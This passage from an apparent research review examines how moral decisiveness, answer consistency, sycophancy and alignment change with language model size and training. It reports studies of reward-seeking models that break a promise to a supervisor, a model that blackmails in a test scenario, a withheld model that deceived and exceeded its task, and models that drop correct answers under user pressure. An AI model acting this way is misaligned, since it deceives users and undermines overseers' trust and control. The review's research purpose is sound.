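Larger models responded more to emotion and relationships, but hardly more to explicit benefits. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the top two size groups together contain only four models. The trend over time also differs between developers, with sensitivity rising in newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek and falling in newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.1 shifted by only 4 to 5 points on each variation.

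The researchers didn't include a control that added a morally irrelevant detail, so some of the shifts might occur because any extra text makes a model somewhat more likely to change its answer. The content does matter to some extent, since the size of the shifts depends on the rule at stake and the kind of reason added.

### Closeness to human judgment

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) reports a scaling law for moral judgment, based on tests of 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

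The crash scenarios vary nine factors, including the age of the people at risk, how many there are and whether they are crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much a change in it altered a model's probability of sparing someone. If a model spares the young in 70% of cases and the old in 30%, the effect of age is 40 points. The nine effects form a list of numbers for each model, and a similar list describes the average human response. The distance $D$ between the two lists fell with model size $S$:

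$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by about 21%. Size explained half of the variation between models ($R^2 = 0.50$), though Takemoto had to rely on outside estimates of size for closed models. The trend persisted after adjusting for model family, release date and whether the model reasoned before answering, with an exponent of −0.12. Release date did not improve the prediction, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so progress over time would be hard to detect.

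Reasoning also brought models closer to human judgment, especially small models. The fitted coefficients imply that reasoning reduced the distance by about 30% at 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion.

Like the gap between models and real usage for "men and women", this distance is a poor measure of decisiveness. Suppose people's choices show an effect of 40 points in favour of the young. A model that chooses at random has an effect of zero, and one that spares the young in 90% of cases has an effect of 80 points, so both are 40 points from the human average. If larger models moved closer to that average, the distance would shrink equally whether they started from zero and became more decisive or started from 80 and became less decisive.

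Takemoto has published the nine effects for every model, so other researchers could check whether they tend to grow or shrink with model size. This would test decisiveness only indirectly, because an effect near zero can come from an undecided model or from one that makes firm choices based on other factors.

### Choices as an android

The models in the MoralChoice tests read a few sentences and pick an action. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 12 models on *Detroit: Become Human*, a story-based video game whose player controls androids in conflict with people. The models received screenshots and dialogue, kept notes on what had happened, and chose what the android should do next. Their choices determined which scenes they saw later.

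At each decision the researchers sampled many answers, using every possible order of the options equally often. Their certainty score compares the entropy of the answers with the highest entropy possible for that number of options $k$:

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 k}$$

Random guessing scores 0 and a model that always makes the same choice scores 1. In 10 of the 12 models, average certainty was 0.03 to 0.15 higher for dilemmas between people and androids than for the game's other choices. In the other two, it was at most 0.005 lower.

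The moral content of the dilemmas may not be the whole reason. Certainty pools the answers from all orders of the options, so a tendency to favor options by their position lowers it. The models' answers appeared to vary more with order in the other choices, but none of those order effects was statistically significant, so how much they contributed is unclear.

The comparisons between smaller and larger versions of the same model show no consistent effect of scale. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' sizes, but the "mini" versions are presumably the smaller ones.

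| Certainty in human-android dilemmas | Mini version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.955 | 0.832 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.869 | 0.915 |
| o3 | 0.636 | 0.787 |

The first two rows aren't comparable with the third, because Li and colleagues ran those models at a temperature of 0.3, while the o3 models don't let users set one. If a choice depended on a single token, a preference of 60% at temperature 1 would become 79% at 0.3. The lower certainty of the o3 models may therefore come from the settings as well as from their training in reasoning.

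A model can make the same choice every time it reads one version of a dilemma, yet choose differently in another version. In one chapter of the game, an expert offers vital information if the android will shoot another android. GPT-4.1 mini chose to shoot in every sample when it read a short text version of this dilemma, but it never shot in the full game. Nine of the 12 models changed their choices significantly between the two versions.

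### Is certainty about a dilemma a merit?

Li and colleagues argue that moral decisions should be stable enough for people to anticipate them and prepare safeguards. They describe o3-mini's choices as close to a coin flip and would keep such a model away from moral decisions. That description fits one scene, in which the model chose to push an attacker 51.7% of the time. But its average certainty of 0.636 is well above chance, equivalent to a split of about 93 to 7 between two options.

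Predictability is valuable, but a predictable model can consistently make bad choices. In another chapter, a violent father threatens his daughter and orders the family's android not to move. GPT-4o mini, which had the highest certainty of the 12 models, chose to protect the child in only 9.7% of samples. GLM-4.5V, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was also decisive, but it protected her every time, which most people would prefer.

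A model's confidence is harder to judge on contested dilemmas, because they have no agreed answer. One possible standard is how much people disagree. Sauter and Schirmer gave 20 of their dilemmas to 132 people, most of them young Europeans. In 60% of the plain dilemmas, between 30% and 70% of participants would break the rule. By this standard, the newer Claude models and the GPT models are too decisive, because they gave breaking the rule a probability in that range for at most 20% of the dilemmas.

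Giving probabilities in the middle range isn't enough to meet the standard either. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct did so about as often as people, but often on different dilemmas. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, came closer. Its probabilities were in the middle range for half of the dilemmas, and it agreed better with people about which action to prefer.

Everyone in a divided population might still be certain, though. For example, 60% of people might be sure they would break a rule and 40% sure they would keep it. A model that copied this split would randomly give conflicting advice to users with the same problem. An institution that has to treat similar cases alike might reasonably prefer a model that always gives the same answer.

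Sauter and Schirmer set out three policies for developers. A model could refuse to answer moral dilemmas, follow fixed rules whatever the details, or weigh the details roughly as people do. They consider refusal inadequate because users can bypass it and people increasingly use these systems to help make decisions. Fixed rules are consistent but can ignore morally relevant details, such as an action's urgency. Imitating people raises the problem of which people to imitate, and it would reproduce people's favouritism towards family and friends.

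All of the tests so far require the model to pick an action, so they don't measure whether it acknowledges doubt. A model could give the same recommendation about the dying mother every time and still explain that thoughtful people disagree. It would get the same score as a model that gave that recommendation and denied any doubt.

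## Consistency across repeated attempts and under user pressure

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its final answer can greatly overstate how decided the model is. Suppose its reasoning leads to option A in 60% of attempts and option B in the other 40%, and it then gives 99% probability to whichever option the reasoning reached. The margin is 4.6 nats within each attempt but only 0.4 nats across attempts, and researchers can discover this only by running the model many times. Even a preference that is consistent across attempts may change during a long task or when a user disagrees.

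### Splitting error into bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether larger models tend to repeat the same mistake or make different ones each time. A system that competently pursued the wrong goal would keep failing in the same way, whereas an unreliable one would fail unpredictably.

They borrowed a method from statistics that splits error into bias and variance. For a multiple-choice question, let $y$ be a list with a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for each of the others. Let $f$ be the same kind of list for the model's answer in one attempt, and $\bar f$ the average of $f$ over many attempts. Then

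$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\|y-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar f-f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias is the distance from the model's average answer to the correct one, and variance measures how far single attempts stray from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error, over all questions $q$, that comes from variance:

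$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_q \text{variance}_q}{\sum_q \text{error}_q}$$

Suppose the right answer is A, and two models never choose it:

| | Always answers B | Answers B, C and D equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 2 | 2 |
| Bias² | 2 | 1.33 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.67 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.33 |

The second model scores only 0.33 because never choosing A is a consistent mistake. Hägele and colleagues base their main results on a log-probability version of the formula, which would give this model about 0.63. Scores from the two versions therefore aren't comparable, although the researchers found similar trends with both.

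### Easy and hard questions

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 5,700 MMLU questions, with reasoning switched on. Each model answered every question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt. The researchers then sorted the questions into equal groups by how long the 32B model reasoned about them. Models were less accurate on questions that took more reasoning, so the groups run roughly from easy to hard.

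Larger models were more accurate in every group. On easy questions, error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, fell with size. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, a trend that Hägele and colleagues describe as noisy. Bias and variance both fell with size even on the hardest questions, but variance fell more slowly, so its share of the remaining error grew. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

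### A ratio can rise while inconsistency falls

Error-incoherence compares one quantity with another, so it can rise because a model makes fewer consistent mistakes. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that when each attempt yields a single letter, the log-probability version comes close to a simple ratio:

$$\text{error-incoherence} \approx \frac{\sum_q (1-p_{\text{mode}})}{\sum_q (1-p_{\text{right}})}$$

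Here $p_{\text{mode}}$ is the share of attempts that give the model's most common answer to a question, and $p_{\text{right}}$ is the share that give the right one. The ratio is roughly the number of answers that depart from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Consider two models on a test of 100 questions:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 50 questions | 5 questions |
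| Usually right | 50 questions, 80% of the time | 95 questions, 95% of the time |
| Answers that depart from the usual one | 10% | 4.75% |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 9.75% |
| Error-incoherence | 17% | 49% |

The large model changes its answer half as often as the small one, but its error-incoherence is almost three times as high. Most of the consistent mistakes are gone, so occasional slips make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

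Graham and colleagues ran invented answers through the released code of *The Hot Mess of AI*. A model that was right in eight of nine attempts scored 1.000, and one that gave the same wrong answer in eight of nine scored 0.125, although both departed from their usual answer once. The squared-error version has the same problem, giving them 0.89 and 0.11.

They also reanalysed the original data with four other measures:

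- the entropy of a model's answers to a question
- how often two attempts disagree
- how often an attempt departs from the most common answer
- how often a model misses a question that it usually gets right

In all three model families, all four measures were lower in the largest model than in the smallest, both on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The largest models were therefore more decisive than the smallest even where their error-incoherence was higher.

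Error-incoherence is still useful for predicting whether trying again would help. A model that is wrong because of an occasional slip will probably get the question right on another attempt, but a model with a consistent misconception won't. However, the ratio is a misleading measure of how inconsistent a model is.

### Longer reasoning and more inconsistent mistakes

The evidence on reasoning length is more uniform than the evidence on size. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini as well as Qwen3. Their tasks included multiple-choice questions, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix faults in real software. For SWE-bench, they recorded which of the project's tests each attempt passed. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Reasoning length also predicted error-incoherence better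 than model size did.

Difficult questions tend to require more reasoning, which could explain the result. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each model's attempts at the same question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer attempts may spread over more of a question's options no matter who writes them. Perhaps only one or two options can be defended in a few lines, while a longer argument can make almost any of them look plausible. An attempt might also run long because the model is undecided, which would make length a symptom of inconsistency rather than a cause.

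Telling a model to reason more can make it more consistent on average, even if its unusually long attempts are its least consistent. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model reasons, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on rephrased questions. Larger models were more accurate and more consistent across the rephrasings, and switching on long reasoning improved both.

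Long tasks pose a further problem because an early mistake can affect everything that follows. A model with a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step completes 100 steps without one only 37% of the time. Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up in this way unless something corrects it, but they did not test this mechanism.

Averaging a model's answers over repeated attempts is one possible way to reduce inconsistency. In one experiment, researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as statistical theory predicts, and bias didn't change. If bias² and variance start out equal, averaging ten attempts cuts error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, from 50% to 9%. But averaging can't remove a mistake that a model makes every time, and it is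 impractical when an agent's actions can't be undone.

### A network that imitates an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a function. This gave them a setting where the goal was known exactly. The function had four variables and a single minimum at $b$:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^\top A\,(x-b)$$

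The matrix $A$ made the function much steeper in some directions than in others. A conventional optimiser generated 20,000 paths towards the minimum in steps of fixed length. The transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, learned to predict each step from the current position. The researchers then started each network from 4,096 points and let it follow its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

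Larger networks ended closer to the minimum, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The variance here comes from differences between starting points, not from inconsistency between repeated attempts. The networks always took their most probable prediction, so the same starting point always led to the same path.

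The forum user RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects to the interpretation of bias. The smaller networks lost the correct path and got stuck, which produces a consistent error even without a wrong goal. A fall in bias could therefore show that larger networks were better at reaching the minimum, not that they had learned a better objective.

### The argument over "incoherence"

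RobertM also argues that the results on size are mixed at best. In Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. RobertM objects to the word "incoherence" because it suggests a confused system. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have almost entirely incoherent errors, even though it rarely made any.

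A commenter on the post added that inconsistency can be the best policy. A good poker player varies their play on purpose, and a writer may want a different draft each time. Counting every departure from the average as error would penalise both.

One of the researchers replied that "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. He or she also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* originally used "incoherence" and now uses "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and call the result on long tasks their most robust finding.

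Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, apologised for the blog post but defended the paper. He argued that a powerful model whose rare errors were mostly variance would be safer than one whose errors were mostly bias, because any unintended goal would differ from one attempt to the next. He also pointed out that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison.

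Those two settings, the optimiser experiment and a survey, are weak evidence about language models, though. In the survey, 11 people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models, with some people ranking by intelligence and others by coherence. Only the third setting tested released language models of different sizes, and its results were mixed.

### Questions without a right answer

Error-incoherence doesn't apply to questions without a right answer, such as a choice between a kayak and a sporting record or a contested moral dilemma, because bias is the distance from the right answer. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues instead converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how much these lists varied. The lists generally varied more when the reasoning was longer. In one of their most extreme multiple-choice examples, Sonnet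 4 kept switching between two answers to a question about being disconnected.

A model's answers to such questions may vary even if its preferences are stable. Graham and colleagues mention two possible reasons. The question may be ambiguous, so that the model interprets it differently each time, or the model may be indifferent between the options.

They tried to exclude both by writing 175 short questions that were high-stakes or had a clear-cut answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the 20 replies into groups, putting two replies in different groups if no single speaker could sincerely hold both, and they calculated the entropy over the groups.

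Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged only 0.06 nats, and each took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Versions of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had fine-tuned on narrow datasets were much less consistent. One of these, trained on code with hidden security flaws, averaged 0.89 nats. When asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 replies, whereas the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time.

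All these versions came from the same model, so size can't explain the difference. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency in the two models where the researchers tried it. The low scores of the standard models are harder to interpret, because the researchers chose questions on which a well-trained assistant should not waver.

Resampling is also a fairly weak test of consistency. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), four models answered factual and mathematical questions in seven equivalent wordings, five times each. Rewording a question changed whether the answer was right more often than resampling did in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. On a test of popular misconceptions, two answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

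### When a user disagrees

A user's opinion challenges a model's answer more directly than a new wording does. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 open assistants, the smallest with a billion parameters, on 42,608 factual questions with short answers. Each model answered each question on its own, then with a user's correct opinion, then with an incorrect one. The researchers phrased the opinions in 21 ways, such as "I am very sure that the answer is X".

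The table shows average rates over all models, with each of nine topics counting equally:

| Model's answer without an opinion | User's opinion | Model's new answer | Rate | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 19.5% | Falls |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 4.5% | Falls |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 52.8% | Rises in most families |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 9.6% | No clear trend |

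Larger models kept their correct answers more reliably. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters, with little beyond that. But every model was less accurate after an incorrect opinion than without one. The second row suggests that extra text alone sometimes changes an answer, so disagreement may not account for the whole 19.5%.

Seo and colleagues always took the most probable next token, and five repeated runs on a sample of questions produced identical answers. These models would therefore have passed a resampling test perfectly, but a model can repeat an answer every time and still abandon it when a user suggests another.

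Larger models answer more of the difficult questions correctly, so their correct answers include ones that should be easier to dislodge. They still hold their correct answers better than smaller models do, which makes the trend more convincing. The same selection effect means that the flat trend in the last row of the table doesn't show that size is no help. A large model's remaining errors are mostly on very hard questions, where it may have little chance of correcting itself.

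Margins suggest two possible reasons for the greater resistance. Let $\Delta$ be the log-probability of the model's right answer minus that of the user's wrong one, before the user speaks. If the opinion shifts this difference by $s$ nats towards the user's answer, the right answer stays ahead only when

$$\Delta > s$$

An answer with a margin of 3 nats stays ahead after an opposing shift of 2 nats but not after one of 4. Larger models might have wider margins, or the same opinion might shift their probabilities less. Seo and colleagues didn't separate these explanations, but researchers could by recording the probabilities of both answers with and without the opinion.

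The size of the shift depends on wording. The prompt "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" lowered average accuracy by 29 points, to 28%, when X was wrong. The next most effective wording, which attributed the claim to an expert, lowered it by 16 points. Claims about the user's own expertise made little difference. The "we" wording may work partly by asking the model to report a shared opinion instead of its own.

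Some of the user opinions counted as incorrect were also nearly right. When Seo and colleagues asked what sort of creature a water moccasin is, models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 84% of cases, but the user's suggestion was sometimes another valid label at a different level of generality, such as "reptile" for a snake.

Seo and colleagues also measured how much a user's opinion changed a model's confidence, defined as the average log-probability of its response. When the user supported the model's correct answer, confidence tended to rise more in larger models, even in the unusual cases where the model then switched to a wrong answer. The researchers don't report the same comparison for cases where a model gave up a correct answer because the user disagreed, so their results don't show whether larger models are more confident when they give in.

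The comparison is also between confidence in two different answers, the one the model abandoned and the one it adopted. If larger models abandon correct answers mainly when they are unsure of them, their confidence could rise simply because it started low. Measuring a model's confidence in both answers before it saw the opinion would help test this explanation.

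## Predicting the alignment of larger models from smaller ones

Safety researchers do much of their work on small models because large ones cost far more to train and test. Suppose a family of coding assistants has a rule against deleting a user's files without permission. The 1-billion-parameter version follows it in 95% of test cases and the 10-billion-parameter version in 99%, so the developer infers that a 100-billion-parameter version will be at least as reliable. The developer is assuming that the larger model will also favor following the rule, by at least as large a margin, and that whatever makes the small models comply will still operate in the large one.

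### What one nat is worth

If a model samples its choices at temperature 1 and has a margin of $\Delta$ nats in favour of the rule, it breaks the rule with probability

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}} \approx e^{-\Delta}$$

Each nat of lost margin therefore multiplies violations by about 2.7.

| | Margin of 7 nats | Margin of 6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Result on a test of direction | pass | pass |
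| Violations per million choices | about 900 | about 2,500 |
| Expected violations in 1,000 test choices | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Tasks of 1,000 choices with at least one violation | 60% | 92% |

Both models would usually score above 99% on a benchmark of 1,000 sampled choices. A researcher would need about 11,000 samples from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them. With access to the log-probabilities, the researcher could detect it with far fewer cases.

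Models with the same average margin can also break a rule at very different rates. A model with a margin of 7 nats in every case breaks the rule about 900 times per million. A model with 12 nats in half the cases and 2 nats in the other half has the same average, but it breaks the rule about 60,000 times per million, almost always in the 2-nat cases. A larger model could therefore have a wider average margin than a smaller one and still break the rule more often, so a scaling study needs to report the lowest margins as well as the average.

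### How extrapolation goes wrong

Many comparisons in this field use only two or three model sizes. Suppose the margin follows a straight line against the logarithm of model size, with random scatter of 0.1 nats between models. If a researcher measures three sizes from 1 to 10 billion parameters, evenly spaced on the log scale, and uses them to predict a 100-billion-parameter model, the 95% prediction interval is about 3.1 nats either side of the line. The violation rate could then be about 20 times higher or lower than predicted. With six sizes over the same range, the interval shrinks to about 0.6 nats either side. Both intervals are optimistic because they assume that the straight line continues up to 100 billion parameters.

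A trend seen in smaller models can reverse in larger ones. In 2022 and 2023, the Inverse Scaling Prize contest collected tasks on which larger language models did worse. In one of the 11 winning tasks, models were asked to give a famous saying with a different last word, and larger models were more likely to finish it in the usual way. Wei and colleagues at Google then tried the tasks on a model with 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance still worsened with size on only four of the 11 tasks, while on six it fell up to a certain size and then recovered, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling.

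They suggested that each of these tasks contains an easier task that distracts from the intended one. Small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the easier one, and large models can identify the intended one. A safety property could reverse with scale for a similar reason, since a small model may leave a loophole unused only because it can't find it.

The choice of metric can make a steady trend look like a jump, or hide it. In the table, the margin grows by exactly 1 nat from each model to the next:

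| Margin (nats) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result on a test of direction | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Follows the rule in one choice | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 99.3% |
| Follows the rule in 20 choices out of 20 | 0.2% | 8% | 38% | 70% | 87% |

Scoring whole tasks would show reliability appearing suddenly around the third model, while scoring direction would show no change. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many supposedly sudden gains in ability came from metrics like whole-task scoring.

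Post-training often changes between sizes too, sometimes in ways that are hard to see. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini whose only post-training was fine-tuning on example responses. They traced one trait, blackmail in a contrived test scenario, largely to the teacher model, the older model that had written the example responses. Replacing the teacher's responses to a small set of prompts with another model's removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts altogether did not. Two sizes of assistant could therefore behave differently because they learned from different teachers, even if the developer used the same prompts for both.

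### Alignment that wears off

A model can pass every test on release and lose its good behaviour when someone fine-tunes it further. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that larger models lose it faster. The paper describes language models as elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing its training data. Suppose a model has learned from a huge pretraining set $D_1$ and a small alignment set $D_2$, and someone then adds a little conflicting data. If $\delta_i$ is the resulting change in how far the model's distribution is from dataset $i$, then up to constant factors

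$$|D_1|\,\delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\delta_2$$

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining set is 100,000 times as large as the alignment set, the model's fit to the alignment set changes about 100,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining set.

To test the idea, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, either positive film reviews or safe replies to users, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models fine-tuned on more good examples started the second stage with better scores but deteriorated faster. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the scores of the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly later. The scores of TinyLlama, a model of fixed size, followed the same pattern when it had been pretrained on more text.

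Three sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a trend. Larger models may also learn faster from any new examples, good or bad, which would produce the same curves even if the models had no tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour. One could check this by fine-tuning each model towards a third behaviour, as far from its pretraining as the aligned behaviour is, and seeing whether larger models also learn it faster.

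Another experiment by Ji and colleagues shows no such growth with size. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each one on the outputs of another. Moving a model back to an earlier stage gave a lower training loss than moving it forward in all 27 comparisons, but the average difference was slightly smaller for Llama 2 13B (0.022) than for Llama 2 7B (0.024). They leave it to future work to measure whether elasticity increases with the number of parameters. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) nevertheless includes larger models' stronger rebound in its summary of the theory.

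If the effect is real, compliance at release is a poor way to compare models of different sizes. Two models could follow a rule by the same margin at release but take very different amounts of fine-tuning to lose it. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, which anyone can fine-tune.

### What reward training selects

The better evidence that alignment changes during development comes from varying the amount of reinforcement learning at a fixed model size. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to find out how far the model's behaviour depended on what it had learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They call this dependence reward-seeking. Ordinary tests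 can't detect it, because a model pursuing the grader's approval acts the same as one pursuing the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

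| Broke the promise | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards completion | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.7 nats | 4.2 nats |

The late checkpoint was also more honest than the early one when, according to the documents, honesty was rewarded. A researcher who tested only that condition would have concluded that further training improved the model. In 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader on style also rose on average over the training run, while the balance between other authorities changed little.

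The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the procedure on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed.

A theory of how traits spread could help predict when this will happen. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each response $y$ by a weight $w(y)$ that averages 1, and $s(y)$ measures how strongly the response shows some trait. The average level of the trait then changes by

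$$\Delta \bar s = \text{Cov}(w, s)$$

Rewarded responses get higher weights, so a trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in rewarded responses, even when the reward isn't based on that trait. The paper illustrates this with a simulated policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Traits became more common if they correlated positively with reward and less common if they correlated negatively.

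Suppose 30% of a model's responses are tailored to the grader and earn 0.2 points more on average than the rest. If each update raises the log-odds of tailoring by a tenth of that advantage, and the advantage stays constant, 100 updates raise the log-odds by 2 and bring tailoring to 76%. A smaller model that can't work out what the grader rewards would get no advantage from trying, so the same training wouldn't make tailoring more common. A small-scale trial of the training procedure would then look safe because the model was small.

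Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Training diversity may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Suppose a training budget can add 20 nats to the log-odds of a strategy that always earns reward. If the developer spreads that budget evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them gains 2 nats. A general strategy that started 10 nats behind every such trick finishes 8 nats ahead. With a single environment, the trick and the general strategy both gain 20 nats, so the general strategy stays 10 behind. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a toy model. With enough diversity, reward-seeking wins no matter how rare it was at the start, and the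 diversity required follows a power law.

According to these theories, the amount and variety of reward training matter at least as much as the number of parameters. Leading developers keep increasing the amount of reward training, so a new model may differ from its predecessor in a way that tests of smaller or less heavily trained models would miss.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. So a newer model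 can be more capable and still fall short in alignment tests. But OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, and these reports don't separate the effect of parameter count from that of post-training.

### Does alignment training carry over?

A developer who wants to rely on small-scale results also needs the training method to generalise. Most studies test whether good behaviour carries over from one kind of situation to another, not from one model size to another. But if a method fails to generalise between situations, a small model's success on a test is weak evidence of how a larger model will behave in other situations.

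*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) tests how models act as agents in fictional ethical dilemmas, such as whether to misuse their tools. Training older Claude models directly on similar cases improved their scores on this test but not in separate audits. Training them on chats in which they advised users facing ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although the chats involved no tools and the models did not face the dilemmas themselves. Training on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why) also helped. These last improvements survived later reinforcement learning.

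The meaning of a pass therefore depended on how the model had learned to pass the test. Training on the reasons for a rule may generalise better than training on examples of obedience. Consistent with this, Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) found that teaching models the content of the document describing their intended behaviour improved how they generalised from later alignment training.

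The same method can also work on one model and barely work on another. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) followed up an OpenAI result by rewarding open models for traits such as truthfulness. GPT-OSS-20B improved on new subjects and alignment benchmarks, and it better resisted prompts that told it to play a bad character. The effects were much weaker on two newer models, including a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough to teach the newer models much and that those models had less room to improve. If the newer models did have less room to improve, their margins may still have widened, because scores near the maximum wouldn't show it.

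### When small models are a better guide

Extrapolation sometimes works within a single training run, where the model, data and reward stay the same. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen and colleagues, 2026) found that the main component of the parameter changes during reinforcement learning moved in nearly a straight line. Extending that line from early checkpoints sped up training by as much as 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. The paper tested this on 13 models and 10 training algorithms. Predicting a larger model from a smaller one is harder because more things change. Losing a few percent of performance is also less tolerable in safety than in reasoning.

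The evidence suggests that predictions across sizes deserve more trust under certain conditions. The training text should contain plenty of one-sided evidence for the rule, as it does for verbs such as "donate", where margins widened fairly steadily with size across the Pythia models. Loss should fall with each increase in size, because in the word-order experiment the largest models predicted text worst and margins shrank. The models should share a post-training recipe, including the teacher model, and researchers should train several copies of each size.

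Predictions from small models are also more reliable when those models are already capable of the violation. If a model can't find the loophole, reason about its grader or carry out a long plan, its clean record reflects inability and doesn't show whether it would refrain if it could. Researchers can partly check for this by instructing a small model to break the rule and seeing whether it succeeds.

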